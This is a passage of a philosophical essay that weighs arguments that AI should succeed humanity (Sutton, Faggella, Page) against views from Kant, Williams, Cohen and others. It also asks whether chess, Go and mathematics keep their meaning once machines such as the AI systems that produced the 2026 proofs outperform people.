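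Even if all four steps are right, they show only who will have power, and powerful beings can be worse than those they replace. Patel pointed out that people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though Nazis are human. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and added that any change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to combine with his argument that succession is inevitable, because succession couldn't be both if most people refused to give way.

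Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues more directly that succession would be good. He describes a "worthy successor" as an entity that is more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and "subsequently" has more moral value. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, which he called perhaps the most precious thing in the universe. He thought people should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience forms of bliss that people cannot imagine. A researcher from a major AI company said over drinks that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing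 and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees also sees humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds, but the title of his interview with Faggella on The Trajectory, *If they're conscious, we should step aside*, makes stepping aside conditional on the machines being conscious. If the successors felt nothing, consciousness would end with the last person or animal, however much the machines built afterwards. Anil Seth considers conscious AI unlikely, and no one has a reliable test for it.

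Successionists also accuse their opponents of prejudice. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for objecting to a future in which digital minds take over. The philosopher Peter Singer had popularised the term "speciesism" in the 1970s, in defence of animals. He argued that a pig's pain doesn't matter less just because the pig isn't human. By the same reasoning, a machine's happiness would not matter less just because the machine was made of silicon.

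This charge is awkward for anyone who also calls machines our children. Parents favour their own children over other people's, and Moravec and Sutton rely on that feeling when they ask people to be proud of AI. If favouring one's own kind is a prejudice, then a machine's descent from us is no reason to favour it.

### Mattering more or creating more value

Faggella's word "subsequently" joins two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that abler minds matter more, so that their interests take priority over ours. The other is that abler minds would create more value, for example by being happier or by making better decisions. Philosophers who judge outcomes by adding up how well everyone fares can write the total as

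total value = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃ + …

where *u* is how well each being's life goes and *w* is how much that being counts. A successor that matters more has a higher *w*, and one that merely has a better life has a higher *u*.

Suppose a person and a machine are in equally bad pain and a technician can help only one. If the machine matters more, the technician should help the machine. If it is only capable of greater happiness at other times, the two pains count equally and the technician could toss a coin. Similarly, a surgeon may do far more good than a patient, but that doesn't make the surgeon's broken leg more important than the patient's.

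The research group Forethought presents a case for handing decisions to AIs based on the value they would create. It expects AIs to make much better decisions than people on many important subjects. It also argues that AIs should be free to revise their values through careful philosophy, since a world that locks in something close to current human values would probably miss almost all its potential value. If this is right, it supports letting AIs decide a great deal but not getting rid of people, who could go on living in a world that AIs ran well.

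Successionists who want machines to replace people therefore need to explain why the two could not coexist. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation of machines spread across the solar system could leave people the whole planet and give up almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an AI indifferent to people would take that sunlight anyway, but his prediction gives no reason why it should.

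Someone who wanted the greatest total happiness would still object to leaving people the Earth, because even that small share of sunlight could support a great many happy machines. On this view, a person matters only as a cup matters to someone who cares only about the wine. The philosopher Tom Regan used this image to criticise utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. The same criticism applies to Faggella's torch. If only the flame matters, someone with a better torch can throw the old one away. But people care about one another, not only about the happiness each person contains.

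### Dignity and price

Immanuel Kant gave a reason not to judge people's worth by their abilities. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Something with dignity has no equivalent, and its worth does not depend on what it achieves. Kant put skill and diligence at work among the things with a market price, so the qualities that performance metrics record, such as speed and accuracy, are ones he thought other things could replace.

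Kant held that a person has dignity because they can act on moral principles. A typist who loses a job to a machine keeps the same dignity. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how much machine happiness would compensate for killing someone. Kant's argument therefore challenges adding up value across beings, not just the numbers successionists put into the sum.

Kant had earlier been more willing to rank minds. In a 1755 book on the heavens, he speculated that the inhabitants of the outer planets were cleverer than people, and that some of them would admire Isaac Newton only as people admire an ape. His later distinction allows for such beings, and implies that they would have dignity if they could act morally, as would a machine that could do so. They would have no more dignity than Newton or a bricklayer, because dignity does not come in degrees.

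The argument has a serious gap because newborns and people with advanced dementia cannot act on moral principles. Some Kantians answer that these people belong to a kind of being that normally can, or that they once had or will have the capacity. Those answers base dignity on a person's kind, or on their past or future, rather than on what they can do now, and they need a further argument to show why that should count.

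Kant's distinction also protects existing people better than it protects humanity's future. A successor that killed people or sterilised them by force would violate their dignity. But if people gradually chose to have no children and left the world to machines, nobody would have treated anyone as replaceable, so anyone who thinks something would be lost needs another reason.

### The argument from disability

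If greater ability makes a being matter more, then a brilliant person matters more than an average one, and someone with a severe intellectual disability matters less than either. Most people find that conclusion abhorrent, so they have good reason to reject the premise. This is probably the quickest objection to obsolescence of worth, because it relies only on the conviction that a hospital should not give patients lower priority for being bad at arithmetic, and needs no theory of what dignity is.

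The objection applies to more than intelligence. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel points out that nobody gives people more moral weight for feeling joy and sorrow more intensely, or for being more rational, productive or creative. These are the main qualities in which successionists expect machines to surpass humans.

A successionist can reply that differences in ability between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence. Most people think a human matters more than a frog, and they usually explain this by citing things that humans can do and frogs cannot. If ability explains that ranking, a machine as far above us in ability as we are above frogs might matter more than we do.

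Others accept part of the abhorrent conclusion. Singer and the philosopher Michael Tooley reserve the word "person" for a being that is aware of itself as existing over time. By that definition, a newborn is not yet a person and someone with severe dementia may no longer be one. Singer thinks killing a being with this awareness is more serious, though he gives equal suffering equal weight, whoever feels it. Disability advocates have protested against his views for decades. The argument from disability can't refute someone who accepts its conclusion, but it does show what their view implies.

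Singer's own work also gives little support to Page. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he asked how greater intelligence could entitle people to exploit animals when it doesn't entitle one human being to use another. By the same reasoning, if species is irrelevant, a machine's interests deserve the same weight as similar human interests, but not more just because the machine is cleverer.

### Thresholds and degrees

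Many philosophers explain how people can matter equally and still matter more than frogs by saying that moral status has a threshold. John Rawls compared this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. Everyone with enough of the relevant capacity has full moral status, and having more of that capacity makes no difference. On a graded view, status keeps rising with capacity.

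| View | Two people of unequal ability | A mind far abler than any person |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | The abler one matters more | Matters more than people |
| One threshold | Matter equally | Matters as much as people |
| Several thresholds | Matter equally if no threshold separates them | Matters more only if it passes a higher threshold |

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan considered whether people who greatly improved their own minds would matter more than everyone else. He defended a threshold based on the capacity to give reasons and answer to them, which is close to what agency means in the dispute over machine judges. In his view, everyone who has this capacity is a full member of the moral community, and exercising it better does not raise their status. Buchanan could not rule out a higher status completely, but he doubted that anyone could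 say what it would consist of. He worried more that the enhanced might have the power to treat others as inferiors, whatever their real status.

Jeff McMahan is less sure that the threshold can explain why greater ability stops mattering above it. *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008) asks how people can all be moral equals when they differ in the same capacities that seem to raise them above animals. If those capacities make such a difference between a mouse and a human being, a defender of the threshold has to explain why they stop making any difference once a mind reaches our level. Because human beings proposed the threshold, its position just below their own level looks suspiciously convenient. The problem also affects people who fall below the threshold, since one high enough to exclude every animal will probably exclude some human beings. Lowering it to include everyone would bring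 in many animals.

Schwitzgebel describes two ways a mind could outrank ours even if all people are equal. It might have so much more of the relevant capacity that it differed from ours in kind. Or it might have a status-raising capacity that we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. The second possibility is hard to disprove, but it is also hard to act on, because if people could not recognise the capacity, they could not check whether a particular machine had it. A machine or its owner would also have an obvious motive to claim that it did.

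His remaining worry is about counting. An AI might split into a hundred copies and later merge them again, and there may be no correct answer to how many beings it is. Equality would then give people little protection. If each of a trillion machine minds counted exactly as much as each of eight billion people, the people would make up

8 billion / 1,008 billion ≈ 0.8 percent

of the total. No machine would matter more than any person, but a decision that simply added up everyone's interests would nearly always favour the machines. Anyone who wants to protect people from this has to limit how far interests can be added up, or limit the number of copies.

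These arguments allow that an AI could have moral status. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter morally on both graded and threshold views, and a machine that passed Buchanan's threshold would be our moral equal. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people might in some contexts regard them more as citizens than as tools. Someone can agree with him about slavery and still deny that AI systems should take over from humans.

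### Attachment to what already exists

People might have reason to keep humanity even if a successor were better in every respect. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended what he called a conservative attitude, a bias in favour of keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. For example, a parent would refuse to exchange their child for another, even if they agreed that the other child was cleverer and happier.

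A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection in which the essay appears, gives three grounds for this attitude. A thing can have personal value because of its relationship to someone, as a wedding ring does. It can also have particular value for being the very thing it is, so a person who admires an old building wants that building to survive, even if an equally good one could replace it. The third ground is that people should accept some things as given rather than treat everything as something to improve.

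Philosophers disagree about what explains the attitude. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting explanations. He thinks the last, which focuses on what happens to the object itself, can solve problems he finds with the first two. This is easiest to understand with people, since someone who dies to make room for a happier successor gets none of the successor's happiness. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows that people who judge actions only by their results can also explain many of Cohen's cases, by counting an object's history as part of its value. A perfect copy of an old building is then worth less than the original. But if history simply adds to an object's value, a good enough replacement could still be worth more.

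Cohen's bias toward existing things is not absolute either. Someone who gave existing things ten times the weight of possible replacements would refuse a successor five times as valuable as humanity but accept one 20 times as valuable. Faggella promises value beyond anything people can imagine, so a fixed bias would not rule out the successor he describes. Cohen's argument is stronger if the value of a particular thing cannot be measured on the same scale as the value of its replacement. Few parents, for example, would name an amount of extra happiness for which they would let their child be replaced.

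Everyone alive now will eventually die, and no one yet loves a particular person who will be born in the year 3000, so love for individuals can't be the whole reason to want human beings to exist then. Many people also care about families, languages and traditions that they hope others will continue, and these are particular things in Cohen's sense. This attachment provides the reason missing from Kant's distinction for why a peaceful and voluntary end to humanity could still be a loss.

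In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery writes that she would rather have human descendants spread slowly through space than have a better AI produce more "utils", or units of value. She imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She regards this as a different kind of process from the evolution of chimpanzee-like ancestors into people.

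Panickssery calls her preference for her own kind biologically hardwired. A commenter in the discussion of her essay, *There are two moral worldviews*, answered that he also had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. He is right that biology alone doesn't justify a preference. But people suppress an urge to hurt others because acting on it would harm someone, and a wish for grandchildren need not harm anyone. The two cases would be more alike if keeping the world for humans required mistreating conscious machines.

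Panickssery accepts that building a worthy successor would be worthwhile if human extinction were nearly inevitable. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and similarly consider a successor only if something like an incurable virus brought humanity to the brink. Faggella's machine, by contrast, would displace humans who might otherwise survive.

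### Williams and Singer on taking sides

The philosopher Bernard Williams went further than Cohen and defended loyalty to the human species itself. In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, he starts by denying that there is any cosmic point of view from which some beings are more important than others. He concludes that people make no mistake about the universe when they give priority to human beings, because they may mean only that human beings are more important to them. This directly answers Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe and Faggella's request that people ask "the cosmic questions".

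Critics reply that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams thinks the two work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character, because race alone did not look like a reason. But rescuers who hear that there are human beings in a burning building send help for that reason alone, without first asking how rational the people inside are.

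Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference did not prove the human preference innocent. That answer is fair to Williams, but it means the comparison with racism can't support much of the argument.

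Williams's challenge to his critics is stronger. Those who reject species membership as a basis for moral concern usually substitute a property such as rationality or self-awareness, and Williams asks why that property should count. If they answer that people value it, people also value human beings. If they answer that the world is simply better for containing it, they are again assuming a cosmic scale of importance. A successionist who ranks minds by intelligence faces the same choice. Suffering is a harder case for Williams, as Savulescu's reply suggests, because pain is bad for whoever feels it, and recognizing this doesn't require a cosmic scale. That gives people a reason to care about animals, as Williams accepts, and about any machine that can suffer, but it doesn't give them a reason to rank abler minds higher.

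Williams ends with a story about aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than people at running peaceful societies. They decide that human prejudices cause instability and propose to rid people of them. Some people collaborate and others resist. Williams then supposes that the aliens, who understand human history very well, conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Collaborators who reject every preference for their own species might have to agree, since any reluctance could be one more prejudice. Williams says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

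Singer replied in 2009 that people have heard this question before, in wars and in ethnic and religious conflicts, where people use it to make any doubt about their own side look like treason. He thought people should side with whoever does what is right. He found it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever conclude that removing humanity was the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if it really were the only way, he thought people should overcome their loyalty to the species, as they should overcome loyalty to a tribe.

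Singer is right that loyalty cannot settle every moral question. A person whose country is committing a massacre should not judge it by which side they are on. Williams acknowledged the lies and violence that group loyalty can produce, and said that opponents of speciesism often had a point about how people treat animals. He shows that a preference for humanity can be a reasonable part of ethics, but not how much harm to others it can justify.

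Williams also tells the reader that the aliens are fair and well informed. People deciding about AI would have no such assurance and would have to judge for themselves, often relying on the word of the companies that built the machines. Even Singer's reply would not commit him to most versions of successionism. He imagined humanity's removal as the only way to prevent terrible misery, whereas Faggella recommends a successor largely to create more bliss. Someone can believe that people should make great sacrifices to stop suffering without believing that they should die to make other beings ecstatic.

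### *Magnifica humanitas* and the yardstick of ability

Religious believers often hold that human worth comes from a source no machine could compete with. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, published in May 2026, rejects measuring people by their efficiency and treating human limits as defects. In a passage quoted by Vox, it calls on people "to remain profoundly human" at a time when new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity.

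An atheist can accept both objections, since Kant's distinction supports the one about efficiency and the biology of functions gives a reason to doubt that a limit is automatically a defect. The Church's explanation of why everyone has dignity does depend on a religious premise. In Catholic teaching, God creates every human being in his own image and loves each of them, so a person has this worth before doing anything and cannot lose it. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay made this point in a comment: "One cannot grade what is given." The Catholic account therefore includes newborns and people with dementia, who are difficult cases for Kant.

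The premise also allows for minds more capable than ours. Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that angels have more perfect intellects than people, and he did not conclude that people should make way for them. But someone who doesn't believe in God can't use this explanation and has to rely on a threshold, on attachment or on loyalty to other human beings.

Vox groups the encyclical with a common response to AI that welcomes technology for curing disease but not for augmenting the species. It considers this response an inadequate guide to the future because human beings have always changed themselves, for example through farming, which reshaped their jaws. The line between cure and augmentation is hard to draw, since even a vaccine gives a healthy person new resistance. Still, someone who is unsure how far people should change themselves can be quite sure that they should not disappear.

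Caleb Gross, another critic of the machine comparison, warns against defending people by listing what AI cannot do, because this accepts that ability decides who matters. Someone who says that people matter because no machine can write a good poem, for example, disputes only what machines can do now. William Stewart's appeal to human feeling has this weakness, and so would an appeal to mathematical ability.

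Gross's warning applies less clearly to Kant, though he also bases dignity on an ability, the ability to act on moral principles. A machine that learned to do this would share the ability with people, but it would not lower anyone's worth, because for Kant dignity does not depend on being better at it than others.

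## Does an activity lose its point once machines do it better?

On Kant's account, a mathematician keeps her dignity when a machine outperforms her, but she may still wonder why she should continue doing mathematics. The answer depends on why she does it. People look for a cancer drug because patients need one. If a machine finds it first, the search has lost its main point, and a researcher who cared about the patients should be glad. People play chess mostly for the sake of playing. A checkmate has no use outside the game, so a machine that checkmates faster doesn't give the players anything they lacked. People value mathematics in both ways, because others use the theorems and many mathematicians love finding them.

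### What people get from doing something difficult

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is something a person brings about competently and through a difficult process. Winning the lottery doesn't qualify, because it takes luck and hardly any effort. Bradford measures difficulty by the effort a task demands of the person doing it, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke. The result doesn't have to be useful. Climbing a mountain is still an achievement even though a helicopter can reach the summit in minutes, because the climb is as hard as it was before helicopters.

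In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre explains what else a person can get from such an activity by imagining an adult who offers a child sweets for playing chess, and more sweets for winning. A child who wants only the sweets has every reason to cheat. But the child may come to enjoy the analysis and the competition, and cheating would then defeat the purpose. MacIntyre calls this second kind of reward an internal good, because people can get it only by playing chess or a similar game. He uses the word "practice" for complex, cooperative activities that offer internal goods and have their own standards of excellence. A child who had a machine win the sweets would miss the learning that comes from playing.

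Some activities exist only because people make things hard for themselves. The quickest way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there. Golfers agree to use clubs because there would be no game otherwise. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He thought games were what people would have left to do in a utopia where machines met every need.

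John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that when a machine does the difficult part of a job, the person's contribution may be too small or too easy to count as an achievement, even if the result is as good as ever. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only a partial example. Levent Alpöge guided the approach, which took rare competence, but by his own account Claude outpaced him near the end.

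### Being first and being needed

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman gives the fullest account of what people could lose. He describes fits of dread at the thought that everyone may one day lose their job.

Lederman grew up thinking of discovery as one of life's great prizes, and polar explorers were among his heroes. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to come second. "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again," Lederman writes, and he thinks ideas are similar. If machines reach every worthwhile idea first, nobody can devote a life to discovery. If discovery is also valuable in itself, humanity would suffer a permanent loss.

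Lederman finds this argument tempting but rejects it. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including the discoverer's joy and understanding.

The example is less decisive than it looks because the alien kept its penicillin to itself. If it had shared the drug, which is closer to what people expect from AI, Fleming would have had no one to save. Scott's case also supports the opposite conclusion, since he made much the same journey as Amundsen and felt that it had lost its reward.

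Lederman takes the loss of being needed more seriously. He thinks meeting other people's important needs makes a person's own life go well. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the modern use of the word "robot", a factory manager promises that robots will free everyone from labour. The company's engineer replies that there was "something good in service". Lederman agrees with the engineer that people would lose something valuable if there were no diseases left to cure and no one left to help.

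But he denies that such a world would be worse overall. Most work is unpleasant, and he thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it left us no chance to be heroes. He interprets his dread as grief for a way of life. He compares it to what people feel in his in-laws' valley in Italy, where the local dialects, which have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts, are dying out. The old people there miss their former way of life, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

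Lederman fears that he will stop feeling part of a shared human effort, whatever happens to jobs. He calls his own work a backwater, but he understands enough of science and art to feel part of that effort now. He worries that the work of superintelligent machines would be as incomprehensible to him as human work is to a cockroach, and that even a generous income would not make him feel part of it.

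### Purposes in a world without needs

Nick Bostrom considers this future in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He points out that leisure could lose much of its purpose along with work. If a pill kept people fit, for example, they would have no medical reason to exercise. According to Lederman, Bostrom suggests that loving parents might even leave child-rearing to robots, which would never snap at a child. Lederman isn't sure, because at least some care isn't like curing a fatal disease, and looking after one another may be valuable enough to justify doing it less well than a robot would.

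Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and great art, do things for their own sake, and adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. Some purposes would also require human effort because of what other people want. For example, a bride may want her brother to give a speech at her wedding, and a machine couldn't take his place even if it could write a better speech.

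Purposes of this last kind are Bostrom's best answer to Lederman, because they make particular people needed again. But they mostly depend on personal ties or shared traditions, so they wouldn't replace the experience of a doctor who saves a stranger. Artificial purposes are weaker, because someone who has invented a goal can usually drop it without letting anyone down. Suits raises this problem near the end of *The Grasshopper*, where he imagines people in utopia learning that everything they do is a game. He suspects most of them would no longer find life worth living, because they need to believe they are useful.

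In the comments on Lederman's essay, a reader named Jason Polak similarly objected that most people can't find real meaning in games and hobbies. Lederman answered that academics may be worse at this than other people because they love their jobs so much. Neither had evidence about a world where people's work isn't needed, since nobody has lived in one.

*When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?*, an essay in the newsletter Of Bugs and Men, applies MacIntyre's ideas to the AI people use now. It distinguishes determinate standards, such as correct spelling, which a person can meet in only one way, from indeterminate ones, such as persuasive argument, which people can meet in countless ways. Choosing among many possible arguments takes practical reasoning, and the essay argues for protecting that reasoning from automation. It calls a spellchecker "tool AI" and a chatbot that writes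 the argument "substitutive AI".

The essay proposes a test in which someone hides the finished work and asks its supposed maker to explain the choices behind it. A student who struggled to write a paper will be able to say why the second paragraph comes before the third, even if the paper is worse than what a chatbot would have produced, while a student who had a chatbot write it won't. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine's superiority makes their own effort worthless, because a person can get the internal goods without producing the best result.

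However, the distinction between the two kinds of standard does not fit every activity. A calculation is either right or wrong, yet some people devote their lives to calculating. Lederman mentions William Shanks, who worked out 707 digits of π by hand in 1873, with a mistake at the 527th. Shanks later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. By the 1940s a machine could have made the table in a day, yet the essay would still call that machine a tool. It leaves the question of whether determinate standards can also give life meaning for a later instalment.

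The essay also treats internal goods as psychological rewards for the individual. MacIntyre thought that excellence in a practice benefits everyone who takes part, as when a painter shows other painters a new way to see the sea. A painter could pass the test and still be disappointed to have nothing new to offer other painters. The test shows that someone did the thinking, but Lederman also wants the thinking to be useful to others.

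### Chess and Go after the machines won

People still play chess a generation after machines surpassed them. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2006 a program running on an ordinary personal computer could beat the world champion in a match. In December 2022, Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members. That figure counts accounts, many of them inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many newcomers. It is still strong evidence against the idea that people lose interest in a game once machines play it better, though it doesn't show that engines made chess more popular.

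In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao note that chess players train with engines, use them to re-examine old theory and look for weaknesses in the engines themselves. But Polak complained that the world championship has become less interesting because so much now depends on technical preparation with computers. Players can also use engines to cheat, so tournaments and websites have to police cheating.

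*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues including Thomas Griffiths, evaluates more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a Go program stronger than any person to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also departed from familiar sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be good.

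The timing strongly suggests that players were learning from machines. In MacIntyre's terms, their standards of excellence advanced. But the quality of a move doesn't show how much the player enjoyed finding it. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, lost to AlphaGo four games to one in 2016 and retired three years later. According to Of Bugs and Men, he told The New York Times in 2024 that he "could no longer enjoy the game."

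Lee had also quarrelled with South Korea's association of professional players, so AI may not have been his only reason. Lederman quotes him as saying that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". This loss probably falls hardest on people who played largely to be the best, since nearly everyone else who plays chess or Go has always known that somebody plays it better.

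Generalising from games to the rest of life is risky. Tournament organisers can ban engines, but a firm that banned AI might lose its customers to firms that used it. Chess players can also always start a new game, but nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that a machine has already proved. Polak added that people watch the high jump to see a human jump, but with art they care about the finished work. That is too strong a claim about art, since people pay extra for art made by humans, but it is probably true of bridges and medicines.

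A survey of workers suggests that automation could take over some of what people enjoy most in their jobs. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. Workers were more likely to associate creativity, happiness and freedom with tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up. They associated tasks less exposed to AI with relationships and meeting people in person. The researchers used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, so most of the ratings are predictions of what workers would say. AI might speed up a task and still leave the enjoyable part to the worker. But the employer usually decides which parts to automate, and an employee who enjoys the difficult part can't insist on keeping it the way a chess player can.

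### Mathematicians after the proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematicians were comparing their future to chess before AI could do research mathematics. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, shows a slide from a January 2025 conference with a warning that proofs were suited to the techniques used to master chess.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse* how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, reacted. She had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". She thought the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without help from AI, but she also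 thought that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

In November, researchers published a faster method for a network problem on which Moshkovitz had spent about two years. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas came entirely from AI. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes a similar experience. In August, OpenAI announced a result on a problem behind some of the work that Henry Yuen, a quantum computing researcher, is proudest of. Yuen's first reaction was "Wow", followed by a complicated mix of feelings.

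Being first still mattered to researchers. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton called open problems a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries. These problems give the community long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Wilton's complaint supports Lederman's point about scarcity, because a machine that solves hundreds of open problems in one day uses up goals that might have occupied people for generations.

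But mathematicians also wanted the answers. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In an update to his post, Aaronson invited readers to imagine G. H. Hardy saying that to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of unexpected formulas. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In the blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he says he would be happy to be wrong, so he evidently cares more about the answer than about who finds it.

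### Was the point always to understand?

Many mathematicians responded that proofs are only a means to human understanding. David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Aaronson predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which would probably take years.

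If understanding is the goal, a machine cannot reach it on someone's behalf, but it can take over the job of explaining. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch predicted that people would eventually produce readable versions of the AI proofs. The same post reports that Fortnow had already asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and received one. Mathematicians who want to understand proofs may still have plenty to do, even if they may no longer be needed to explain them to others.

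Omer Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, objects that mathematicians cannot suddenly "pretend that proving theorems was never the point". Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, says that the end goal must always be human understanding, but admits that the end of an era feels sad "for those of us who like to solve problems".

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) argues that moving the goalposts is part of a mathematician's job. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value people assign to them. If someone found a way to make gold cheaply, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering its price. Braverman concludes that the value of mathematics lies in people engaging with it, whether for insight, sport or joy.

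Reingold and Braverman disagree less than they seem to. Reingold is right that solving problems was a large part of the point of mathematics, and mathematicians who deny this are misrepresenting their own history. Braverman is right that mathematicians can choose to value other things from now on. But that choice can't make the wider public need them, and someone who loved solving unsolved problems has still lost something.

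Braverman also argues that society will still need mathematically trained people to keep humans in charge of the machines. This is a better answer to Lederman's worry about being needed than an appeal to joy, but the argument holds only while people can follow what the machines are doing. Moshkovitz already needed AI to read the proof of a conjecture she was an expert on.

### The "god of the gaps" and the Copernican view

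Klowden and Tao wrote their paper in March 2026, before most of these results. They imagine a future in which AI matches or exceeds human experts at everything practical, and consider several responses. One is for mathematicians to treat their subject as the manipulation of symbols, so that it wouldn't matter who did it, but this would not help them decide which problems to study or how to motivate students. Another is to accept that machines will make all human thought redundant, but people who stopped thinking might become unable to understand or control the machines.

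Another response is to insist that human thought has a special quality no machine can share. Klowden and Tao warn that this can turn into a "god of the gaps" philosophy. The phrase originally referred to treating whatever science has not yet explained as evidence of God. In the AI version, people defend human achievement by listing things AI can't do, and that list gets shorter every year.

Events soon illustrated the warning. The paper's claim that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a fully autonomous AI looked out of date by October. Fortnow had written in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game"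 in which sceptics keep naming new things AI must do before they will change their minds.

Tao's hopes for dividing the work may face the same difficulty. Willison (2026) quotes a June IEEE Spectrum article on Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines collaborate, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. But when the mathematician Roman Sauer read OpenAI's October results, he found a trick he had used himself in deeply creative solutions to two very different problems. Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what they do, because retreating to supposedly human qualities would leave them a diminishing role.

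Klowden and Tao prefer what they call a Copernican view. Astronomers learned that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe, but people still have good reason to care about it more than about other planets. Similarly, people could accept that human intelligence is one kind among several and still care most about human thought. The view gives people a reason to value human mathematics even if it isn't the best. It resembles Bernard Williams's claim that human beings can be more important to us without being more important to the universe.

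The comparison fails in one respect, because other planets take nothing away from the Earth, whereas once a machine proves a conjecture, no one else can be the first to prove it. The Copernican view is therefore a better defense of understanding than of discovery, since one person's understanding of a theorem doesn't prevent others from understanding it too.

### What the next generation will want to do

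Lederman expects his grief to end with his own generation, because he thinks children who grow up with such machines will know how to live with them. A remark by Aaronson's son slightly supports this. When he heard about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he said he wasn't even surprised.

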